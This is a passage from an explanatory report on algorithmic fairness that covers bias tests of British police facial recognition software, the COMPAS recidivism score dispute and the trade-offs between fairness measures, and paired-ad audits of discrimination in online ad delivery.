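If a second White volunteer had produced a similar false match, the White rate would have doubled and the ratio would have halved. The press figure of "almost 100 times" for Black women compared with White women has the same weakness. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger. At 0.7, nearly 200 searches for White volunteers returned a false match, and the rate for Black volunteers was still more than four times as high.

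Small samples can hide a gap between groups as well as exaggerate one. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or inconsequential for the people concerned. With few volunteers, a real difference can easily be statistically insignificant. At a setting of 0.85, the FPIR was 1.2 percent for Black women and zero for White women, and the laboratory considered the differences at that setting too small to be assessed as significant. The test included only 60 Black women, so this is weak evidence of equality. Taking ten pictures of each volunteer does not make up for having few volunteers, because a face that the software confuses once is likely to confuse it again. A test report should state how large a gap the test could have missed.

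### Who bears the false matches

When police search with a picture from a crime scene, a false match harms not the person in the picture but someone in the database, who may become a suspect. The software mostly confuses people within the same group, so false matches from searches for Black women fall mainly on other Black women. But when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches at once, the person photographed may face further questions because of a false match.

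The harm also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if the people searched for had the same mix as those arrested in England and Wales, keeping the test database balanced. The table compares each group's share of those arrests with its share of the false candidates ranked first, at a threshold of 0.7.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false candidates |
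|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

With equal numbers of searches for all six groups, Black women made up 37 percent of the false candidates. The laboratory points out that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But the table still clearly shows the algorithm's effect. Black women's share of the false candidates is nine times their share of arrests, while White men's is less than half of theirs.

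### The threshold that police chiefs raised and lowered

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, about 15 months before the government published them. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation based on the council's documents, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match.

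The council's documents acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias, but also described the damage to police work as significant. The two percentages mix true matches with false ones, so they don't measure how many useful leads the police lost. On the laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 percent of the true matches. Perhaps most of the results lost from real searches were false, and the forces lost little of value. Or perhaps blurred pictures from shop cameras give even true matches low scores, so the higher threshold removed them too. The council could have found out by checking how the cases ended for a sample of the lost results, which would have been a better basis for the decision than a count of leads.

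The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software returned the true match in over 99 percent of searches at the police setting. This suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, which the software needed to reach that rate on the laboratory's pictures. At such thresholds, the FPIR for Black subjects on those pictures was at least 5.5 percent. The Home Office says the problem occurs "in a limited set of circumstances." It relies on trained operators to reject the false matches, and has asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

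### Small differences in a large database

A search compares one picture with every picture in the database, so even a tiny chance of error can add up. Let *p* be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people, and *N* the number of pictures. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

FPIR = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in ten million for one group, the formula gives an FPIR of about 1.8 percent over the 180,000 pictures in the laboratory's database. For a group with ten times that chance, it gives about 16.5 percent. About one search in six for a member of the second group then returns a stranger, even though the chance of a false match in a single comparison is only one in a million.

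NIST gives the example of a casino that uses software to look for 500 known cheats. The software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, so each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a false alarm. With 10,000 visitors a day, the staff should expect five false alarms a day.

The national police database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test. With 19 million pictures and the same threshold, the formula gives an 85 percent chance of a false match for the group with the lower risk and nearly 100 percent for the other. The ratio between the groups would be close to 1 because most searches would produce a false match for both. An operator would normally raise the threshold long before error rates got that high, but the system would then miss more true matches.

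The real database also has a different mix of people. If it resembles the arrest figures, it holds about 13 million pictures of White men and 190,000 of Black women, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. A search for a White man would cover over 400 times as many faces from his own group as in the test, and a search for a Black woman about six times as many. By the formula, the gap in false matches per search could shrink or even reverse. A balanced test is the right way to isolate the software's contribution, but its rates do not apply directly to an unbalanced database.

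The formula does not fit every product. NIST cautions that some algorithms adjust each score based on the other scores in the same search, and that others index the database and skip most of the comparisons. With some of these algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the database grows. The British test used only one database size, so it cannot show whether the police software behaves this way.

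NIST therefore recommends testing the installed system offline with large batches of searches and setting the threshold based on the group with the highest FPIR. This limits false matches for everyone but causes extra misses, and as the British figures at 0.9 show, the operator then has to check which groups those misses affect.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought new search software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same volunteers and fillers. The software put the right person first in all 3,513 searches. On its own scale, the lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051. Any threshold between these scores gave no misses or false matches in any group.

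The laboratory also tried thresholds outside this range to see whether any differences remained hidden. The table compares the two products at settings that gave them similar overall false positive rates.

| | Old software at 0.8 | Replacement at 2212 |
|---|---|---|
| FPIR, all subjects | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
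| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| TPIR, all subjects | 99.0% | 100% |

The old pattern is still visible but much weaker, and the laboratory did not find the new software's differences at this setting statistically significant. At very high thresholds, the new software again missed Black subjects more often than Asian or White ones. At a threshold of 7727, for example, it missed about 10 percent of Black women and 4 percent of White men. There would be no reason to set the threshold that high if real searches resembled the test.

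The laboratory identified the ideal range from the same pictures on which it reports a perfect score, so new pictures could narrow or eliminate that range. A stricter test would fix the threshold at, say, 3500 and then apply it to new people. The true rate of false matches could also be above zero. By a common rule of thumb, an error that never occurs in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. The test included just under 600 searches for Black women who were not in the database, so their true FPIR could be around 0.5 percent. It could be higher still, because many searches involved the same woman and so were not independent.

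A larger database may not raise the software's false positive rate much, since in 2019 Grother and colleagues listed Idemia among the developers whose rates hardly depended on database size. But the police are buying a later algorithm, and only a full-scale test can confirm that the same is true of it.

In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test the replacement in police work early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that the department expected the software to become operational that year. Anyone reviewing a search from 2026 needs to know which of the two products ran it and at what threshold, because even the replacement produces false matches if the threshold is too low.

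### Laboratory pictures and street pictures

Both British tests used pictures of generally good quality, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Some volunteers wore sunglasses or hats, and the lighting varied, but the laboratory retook many blurred phone pictures. Police searches, however, use stills from security cameras, dashcams, doorbells and social media. The 2019 NIST study likewise included no images from surveillance video or the internet.

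*Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) argues that such pictures are too clean to predict performance in the street. It cites an independent review of London's early trials with live cameras, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct, though the other 34 were not necessarily all wrong. Live cameras have also improved, and only about one alert in 200 was wrong in 2024–25.

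NIST concedes that it does not have pictures with every kind of defect, but replies that the critics are focusing on the wrong error. Differences in false positive rates between groups already occur with good portraits, so an agency can detect them without street images. Misses are more sensitive to image quality, which can differ by group. A badly exposed picture loses more detail in darker skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs tall people at an angle.

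This is a good argument for using laboratory tests to discover bias, but a weaker one for using them to predict error rates in police work. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) put a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people, and current software ranked it first even when he searched with a picture of his head turned 90 degrees. But he also showed that very small images, 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores for pictures of different people, and that turning the head can increase false matches as well as misses. According to NIST, whether poor pictures widen or narrow the gaps between groups depends on the algorithm. Researchers have yet to work out the details.

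A police force could reduce this uncertainty by testing the software on pictures from its own old cases in which other evidence, such as DNA or a corroborated confession, had established who was in them. Testing at the match threshold it uses in real searches would give error rates for the kind of image its officers use. The force would need enough cases from each group, and it should report results for blurred and clear pictures separately. The sample would still leave out unsolved cases, which may have the worst pictures.

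## Choosing between measures of fairness: recidivism scores

A better face matcher can shrink the gaps between groups on every measure, as the replacement software for the British police did. Recidivism tools, however, are right about two times in three. At that level of accuracy, a tool that treats two groups equally by one measure will usually treat them unequally by another, so somebody has to decide which measure matters most. The best-documented dispute over that choice is about COMPAS.

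### ProPublica's count

The sheriff of Broward County gave ProPublica the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people. The county mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. A new arrest within two years counted as recidivism, but traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not.

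To calculate error rates, the reporters counted medium and high scores as flags because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in these than in low scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

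COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones among people with no new arrest, and had failed to flag White defendants far more often than Black ones among people with a new arrest. The follow-up mistake that Barenstein found inflates the base rates and positive predictive values in this table but hardly affects the error rates.

### The replies

In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that a flag was right about equally often for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates and inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as flags.

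Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who say they are not advocating for COMPAS, published an independent reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They tested for calibration, the accepted standard in educational and psychological testing, and found that the scores were roughly calibrated by race among 5,278 Black and White defendants.

| COMPAS category | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
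|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for White ones. Flores and colleagues found that adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction. The small differences that remain in the table favor Black defendants, since those with low scores had more new arrests than White defendants with low scores.

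None of this refutes ProPublica's error rates. In their reanalysis, Flores and colleagues found false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for White ones. When they counted only high scores as flags, as critics of the cutoff had suggested, the rates fell to 14 and 5 percent. The gap shrank in percentage points but the ratio grew, as ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also points out.

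In the same response, ProPublica misinterpreted the likelihood ratios it had calculated, which show how much a higher score raises the odds of rearrest. A higher score multiplied the odds by 2.23 for White defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. Its table shows the opposite, with rearrest rates of 59 percent for White defendants with higher scores and 63 percent for Black defendants. The rate was higher for Black defendants because they started from higher odds.

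Flores and colleagues also object that Northpointe designed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after a conviction, not for people awaiting trial. This is a good objection to Broward County's use of the tool, but a weaker one to ProPublica, which tested the tool as the county used it.

### Why both sides can be right

Hamilton, in *The Biased Algorithm*, gives a simple explanation of the dispute: ProPublica relied on the false positive rate and Northpointe on the positive predictive value. The two are linked by arithmetic, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out in one equation. With *p* for the base rate, PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates,

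FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The derivation starts with the people who reoffend, a share *p* of the group. The tool flags 1 − FNR of them, so correctly flagged people make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones; at a PPV of 60 percent, that is two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the wrongly flagged share of the group by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

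Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 35 percent in each of two groups of 3,000 people that differ only in their base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 975 | 780 |
| Wrong flags | 650 | 520 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

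The tool correctly flags more people in Group A because more of them reoffend. At a fixed PPV, more correct flags also mean more wrong ones, and these fall on a smaller number of people who do not reoffend. Group A therefore has a higher false positive rate, even though nobody has biased the tool against it.

In the Broward County data, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also rated a larger share of reoffenders as high risk among Black defendants than among White defendants.

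A developer can equalize the false positive rates, but only with a trade-off. Chouldechova calculated that matching them at an equal PPV would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 percent to around 70 percent, so the tool would miss most of the Black defendants who reoffend. The developer could instead let the PPV differ, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. She found that even a small difference in PPV allows a wide range of error rates, and thinks that accepting such a difference may be better in some cases.

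Changing the threshold for everyone does not solve the problem, and neither does switching from flags to scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered tools that give each person a probability. They asked for three things:

- The score is calibrated in each group, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 30 percent reoffend.
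- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a tool can do all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

A small example shows why. The average of a calibrated score over a whole group must equal the group's base rate. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50 and 40 percent, and people who do not reoffend have an average score of 40 percent in both. People who reoffend must then average 60 percent in the first group and 40 percent in the second. If the scores stay calibrated and the averages for people who do not reoffend stay equal at 40 percent, the averages for people who reoffend cannot also be equal.

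Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The result covers any method of assigning probabilities, including a judge's intuition, so abandoning the software would not remove the conflict between the conditions.

### The case for equal error rates

In Broward County, recidivism scores wrongly flagged 45 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend as likely to do so, compared with 23 percent of White defendants who did not reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues take no side, but they observe that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores."

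Chouldechova translated differences in error rates into differences in sentence length. Suppose a judge gives 12 months to everyone the tool flags and 3 months to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the average sentences of two groups then differ by nine months times the difference in their false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who will not reoffend would serve 1.9 months longer on average than White ones. Among those who will reoffend, Black defendants would serve 1.8 months longer on average because their false negative rate is lower.

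Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova compared defendants who were charged with misdemeanors and had few prior arrests, and still found higher false positive rates for Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged as high risk were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

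Advocates of equal error rates can also question the base rates, because uneven policing may explain part of the difference in arrests. But who counts as a false positive depends on the same arrest records, so the error rates are no more trustworthy than the calibration.

### The case for a single threshold

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) starts from what a court is trying to achieve. Jailing a defendant before trial prevents any violent crime he would have committed, but it also does harm. If jailing one person harms society as much as 0.3 violent crimes, the court should jail everyone whose risk of committing a violent crime is above 30 percent and release everyone else, whatever their race.

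A court that equalizes false positive rates while preventing as much crime as possible will almost always need a different threshold for each race. It might jail White defendants with a risk above 10 percent but Black defendants only above 20 percent, so of two defendants with a 15 percent risk, only the White defendant would go to jail. US courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to such a rule.

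Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County to estimate the loss in public safety. They built their own model of violent reoffending, which ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS, and compared several rules that each jailed 30 percent of defendants. The baseline was the single threshold that prevents the most violent crime.

| Rule | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of jailed defendants whom the single threshold would release |
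|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

However, the single threshold jailed 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of White defendants. Among people who committed no violent crime, it jailed 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of White defendants.

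The 7 percent increase in violent crime matters, but it is a rough estimate from one county. It is based on arrests for violent crime within two years, which is longer than most defendants wait for trial. It also depends on keeping the number of people in jail fixed, so that the court releases a higher-risk person for each low-risk person it jails. A county could instead narrow the gap by jailing fewer people from both groups. This would lead to more crime, but the county would not be jailing anyone just to narrow the gap.

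A second argument in the same paper, which does not depend on any estimate, is that false positive rates vary with how risk is spread within a group, even when base rates are equal. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a base rate of 20 percent, and a court jails everyone with a risk above 30 percent. In the first group, everyone has a risk of 20 percent, so the court jails nobody and the false positive rate is zero. In the second, half the people have a risk of 5 percent and half have a risk of 35 percent. The court jails the riskier 500, including 325 of the 800 people in the group who would not have reoffended, so the false positive rate is 41 percent. The rates differ even though the risk estimates are exactly right and the court applies the same rule to everyone.

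An agency can also lower a false positive rate without helping anybody. If the police brought another 800 harmless people from the second group before the court, and the tool correctly gave them low scores, the false positive rate would fall to 20 percent, but the same 325 people would still be in jail needlessly.

Developers can also abuse calibration, as an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows. A developer who wants to keep White defendants out of jail could ignore their individual records and give each one the group's average risk of 20 percent. For Black defendants, the developer could use the full record and assign risks of 10, 20 or 40 percent. Both sets of scores would be calibrated, but with a threshold of 30 percent, the court would jail some Black defendants and no White ones.

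An auditor who has only scores and outcomes cannot tell whether the developer used this trick or the group's members really do have similar risks. To find out, the auditor needs to check whether information the developer left out would have separated high-risk from low-risk people in either group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organization had used the trick deliberately, but they note that carelessness can have the same effect.

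### What the philosophers disagree about

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of these statistical measures are not requirements of fairness. In his example, each person carries a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and people are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads the marks and predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50 percent. Nobody could predict better or more fairly, yet the error rates and the positive predictive value may differ between the rooms, because one room may have more lopsided coins. Of the measures Hedden considers, only calibration within each group is certain to be met.

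Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply she wrote with three colleagues. The mark on a coin is a fact about that coin, but a recidivism tool predicts what a defendant will do from the records of other people who resemble him. He may therefore be penalized for what those other people did. They argue that this is a morally different kind of prediction, and that it may require equal error rates even if predictions about coins do not. The reply weakens Hedden's example as a guide to courts, but it does not show that error rates are the right measure, because the arithmetic about the spread of risk applies to people too.

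Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, separates what an official should believe from what the official should do. If scores are equally accurate for both groups, a judge may believe the same thing about two people with the same score. But fairness usually concerns how the judge treats them, and for that Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged about three Black defendants for every two Black reoffenders it missed, while for White defendants the ratio was about three to four. This looks as if somebody had decided that jailing a Black defendant by mistake was less serious than jailing a White defendant by mistake.

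A single threshold applied to groups with different base rates can produce unequal error ratios, so Hellman treats them as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. This is the most useful position for an auditor, because the ratio is easy to calculate and a large difference is a good reason to look at the inputs, the threshold and the arrest data. Hellman adds that a more accurate tool would reduce the problem.

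Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that people who are equal in whatever justifies a difference in outcomes should have equal prospects of benefit or harm. Under this principle, the choice between fairness measures depends largely on what justifies jailing someone before trial. If the justification is what the person will do, two people who would not commit a crime should face the same chance of jail, which requires equal false positive rates. If it is the person's risk as far as a court can know it, two people with the same risk should get the same decision, which requires a single threshold. Statistics can't show which of these justifies detention. The second fits better with what a judge can know at the hearing, but it places a heavy burden on people who are jailed for crimes they would not have committed.

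Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, respond to the theorem by proposing a weaker condition than calibration, called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. The theorem still holds, because a tool that satisfies only Spanning may not be calibrated, and its scores may mean different things in different groups. A court that gives the scores to judges would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

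### Detention or help

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that a high score harms the person who receives it, but Chouldechova points out that some agencies use scores to decide who gets help. The US federal courts developed one such tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to improve post-conviction supervision. If a high score leads to drug treatment or help finding a job, the harmful error is a low score for someone who goes on to reoffend.

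If Broward County had instead offered a useful program to everyone with a medium or high score, ProPublica's figures imply that it would have left out 48 percent of the White defendants who were later arrested again, and 28 percent of the Black defendants who were. White defendants, rather than Black defendants, would then have the stronger grievance, even though the scores and error rates would be the same.

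Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the interests of the decision maker, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups. Two counties whose tools have the same error rates could do very different amounts of harm if one jails the people its tool flags and the other sends them reminders of their court dates.

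This is a strong argument for looking at the decision before the statistics. Changing what happens to defendants flagged as high-risk can also be easier than changing the tool. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest community supervision in place of jail for risky defendants, which would make every false positive less harmful, whatever the defendant's race. They also cite a randomized trial in Philadelphia, where a risk tool helped the probation department reduce the burden on parolees without a significant increase in reoffending.

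An agency cannot measure welfare from scores and arrests alone. It would also need to know how jail or treatment affected people, and few agencies do. Without that information, error rates by group are a workable substitute if the agency also states plainly how each kind of error harms the person concerned.

A defendant can also object to his treatment without comparing it to anyone else's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls a non-comparative complaint. A court that wrongly jailed 45 percent of harmless defendants of every race would pass a test of equal false positive rates, but each person it wrongly jailed would still have a serious complaint. The number of people harmed therefore needs to be reported alongside the rates for each group.

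### Other groups and newer data

The public argument about COMPAS was about Black and White defendants. Hamilton used the same data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else on several measures of accuracy and fairness, and reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanics. She warns that a tool developed mainly on White offenders may work less well for other groups.

ProPublica's published totals roughly illustrate how a comparison between groups can depend on the measure. Subtracting the Black and White defendants from the totals leaves a mixed group of 1,064 people, including the Hispanic defendants. Their false positive rate was 19 percent, lower than the 23 percent for White defendants. But among those who were flagged, the flag was right for only 56 percent, compared with 59 percent of flagged White defendants, a difference small enough to be chance. An auditor interested in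 Hispanic defendants would need separate figures for them.

Another tool, the LSI-R, has shown the same pattern as COMPAS. ProPublica cites a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release program, in which the LSI-R wrongly classified 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of Whites and 25 percent of Hispanics. Chouldechova reports early findings that the federal courts' tool is calibrated by race but not by gender, so a tool can pass a test for one pair of groups and fail the same test for another.

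Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, looked for the conflict in newer data. He trained four common types of model on US National Institute of Justice records of about 25,750 people. He split the records into 250 parts, then repeatedly trained a model on 249 parts and tested it on the remaining one. This gave him 250 values of each fairness measure, which he used to test whether the average difference between groups could be due to chance.

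The results show the same pattern as COMPAS, with smaller gaps. All four models wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for White people, by 4 to 9 percentage points, while their positive predictive values differed by less than 2 points. The most accurate model was the only one to pass the calibration test, but its false positive rates still differed by 5.4 points.

Joshi also changed each person's recorded race and left everything else the same. In the most accurate model, this altered the predictions for 439 of 14,801 Black people. For 355 of them, the prediction changed from no new offense to a new offense when their recorded race was changed to White. So the model was less likely to predict a new offense for a Black person than for a White person with an identical record, but it still made more false positive errors among Black people as a group.

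His significance tests seem to overstate how certain the results are. He reports a test statistic of 64 for the gap of 5.4 points, while an ordinary comparison of two percentages in a sample of this size would give less than 10. The gap is still far too large to be chance. In one model, he describes a difference of a tenth of a percentage point as significant "reverse discrimination," but a difference that small would matter to hardly anyone, even if it were certain. An auditor should report the size of a gap and its margin of error, and decide beforehand how large a gap would call for action.

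### Making the choice and recording it

Official guidance rarely tells an agency which measure to use. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that policy documents on AI criticize many kinds of unfairness but offer little help in choosing between competing versions of fairness. An agency that uses risk scores therefore has to choose a measure itself, and four steps will make its choice easier to defend.

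The agency **names the harm** by writing down what happens to a person after a flag and after a miss, and who suffers in each case. The description needs to be specific enough to count, such as "a person who would have stayed out of trouble spends three weeks in jail and loses his job," rather than just "bias."

**Choose the measure that counts it.** The right measure depends on the use, and one tool may need several.

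| Use of the score | Harm | Measure to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jail before trial for everyone flagged | Harmless people go to jail | False positive rate, with the number of people wrongly jailed |
| A treatment place for everyone flagged | People who needed help do not get it | False negative rate |
| A judge reads the score and decides | The same score means different things for different people | Calibration at each score |
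| Officers spend limited time on flagged people | Time goes to people who did not need it | Positive predictive value |

For detention, it is sensible to require calibration, so that scores don't mislead judges, and to use the false positive rate to measure harm. If the false positive rates differ a lot between groups, the agency should look for a cause it can correct, such as a missing input or a threshold that is too low for everybody. It should force the rates to be equal only as a last resort, because of the tradeoffs involved and because doing so means treating equally risky people differently.

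The agency should publish the number of people in each of the four cells (flagged or not, new arrest or not) for each group, so that anyone can calculate the measures it did not choose. ProPublica published such tables, so its critics could test its conclusions and readers can check both sides. The agency should also give results at neighboring thresholds, since the ratio of false positive rates in Broward County rose from two to three when only high scores counted as flagged.

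Officials who choose a fairness measure should record their names, the date, the options they rejected and the harm they expected. A county that chose a single threshold would record how many more harmless Black defendants than White defendants it expected to jail, and a county that chose equal false positive rates would record how many additional violent crimes it expected. The date should be earlier than the test results, because an official who has already seen them can easily pick the measure that makes the tool look good. In a study of the arguments over COMPAS, Hamilton (2019) lists the choice of error measure among the strategies the parties used.

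The officials who answer to the public for the jail should be the ones who sign the record. A vendor can explain what each option would do, but it has an interest in favoring the measure on which its product does best. The record should also state which scores lead to detention. ProPublica had to take its cutoff from a sentence in a user guide, so its critics could dispute the cutoff instead of the result.

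## Testing a system from outside: online advertising

ProPublica could check COMPAS because a sheriff gave it the scores, and NIST can test face matchers because developers send in their software. Ad platforms usually keep both their code and their users' data secret from outsiders, and they don't tell advertisers which people saw an ad. But anyone can buy ads, and platforms give advertisers a rough count of viewers by place and sometimes by age and gender. The most convincing tests of ad delivery have come from researchers who signed up as ordinary advertisers.

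### Separating the advertiser's choices from the platform's

A job ad may reach mostly men because the employer asked for men. Platforms have restricted this kind of targeting. To settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers select people by age, gender or ZIP code for housing, job and credit ads. Ali and colleagues point out that these limits don't restrict delivery, the platform's own choice of who in the audience sees an ad. They may even give delivery more influence, since a broader audience leaves the platform more people to choose from.

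Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, list four things that can skew an ad's audience, one of which is the platform. To measure the platform's effect, an auditor has to hold the other three constant.

| Source of a lopsided audience | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's targeting | Targets about equal numbers from each group |
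| The advertiser's stated goal, such as views or job applications | Gives every ad the same goal |
| Who is online, and how much rival advertisers bid for them | Runs the ads at the same time with the same budget |
| The platform's predictions about who will respond | Measures what remains |

The platform controls more of the process than the word "auction" suggests. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula behind the total value score that decides Meta's auctions:

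total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how the user will respond. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta's software bid for them, so the software determines all three quantities, and advertisers see none of them.

### Searching for names and simulating users

The earliest audits examined ads as users saw them. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney searched Google for people's names and recorded the ads that appeared. Ads suggesting that the person had an arrest record were more likely to appear with names given mostly to Black babies than with names given mostly to White babies. In 2015 Amit Datta and colleagues reported experiments with AdFisher, a program that automates browsing and records the ads. Google accounts with the gender set to female received fewer ads for high-paying jobs than accounts set to male.

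Setting the gender of an account improves on searching for names because the experimenter can keep everything else about the account the same. But as Imana and colleagues explain, neither study could separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from other influences, such as competition between advertisers. The pattern Sweeney saw could have arisen because the advertisers behind the arrest ads picked the names themselves, or because Google's software learned which ads people clicked on.

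### Why a science job ad reached more men

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an ad in 191 countries for careers in science and technology and aimed it equally at men and women. More men than women saw it, although the women who saw it were more likely than the men to click on it.

A platform that simply favored people likely to click would have shown the ad to more women, so Lambrecht and Tucker proposed a different explanation, price. If advertisers must pay more to reach women, an ad with a modest bid can go mostly to men even if no person or algorithm has judged that women don't want the job.

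Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by running the same ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men were over 55 percent of the audience at very low budgets and under 45 percent at high ones. The result supports the price explanation, though it can't prove that price caused the gap in Lambrecht and Tucker's campaign. An auditor who gives two ads different budgets may also mistake the effect of budget for an effect of content.

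### A paired-ad audit, step by step

A paired-ad audit runs two ads with the same audience, budget and timing and compares who is shown each. Ali and colleagues developed the method for Facebook, and later researchers have refined it. An audit for racial differences goes like this:

1. Write two ads that differ only in the thing under test, such as the job or the employer. Link both to real openings, so that people who click don't waste their time.
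2. Obtain a list of people whose race is on record. North Carolina publishes its voter records, which include each voter's name, address, race and gender.
3. Encode race as location, because Facebook reports where an ad's viewers are but not their race. Ali and colleagues took 400,000 White voters from the areas around Wilmington and Raleigh, and 400,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Any viewer in Raleigh was then presumably White, and any viewer in Charlotte was presumably Black.
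4. Upload the list as the audience for both ads. The platform matches the names with its users, though it may find only a minority of them.
5. Once the platform has approved both ads, start them together with the same budget and goal. Recent audits have spent $50 on each ad over one day.
6. Count each ad's viewers by location and discard those in places outside the plan. Ali and colleagues had to discard about 10 percent, perhaps because people were traveling or had moved.
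7. Compare the share of Black viewers between the two ads.
8. Repeat the test with the places swapped, so that the Black voters come from Raleigh and the White voters from Charlotte.

The last step helps avoid mistaking local tastes for racial differences. If people in Charlotte especially liked one of the ads, it would seem to appeal more to Black users in the first run and to White users in the second. A gap that keeps its direction after the swap is unlikely to come from location.

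Some viewers will still be counted in the wrong group, for instance because they moved from Raleigh to Charlotte. If a share *e* of the viewers counted in each group belongs to the other, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2*e*). With 5 percent in the wrong group, a gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 9. Such errors make an audit understate a difference, as long as they affect both ads equally.

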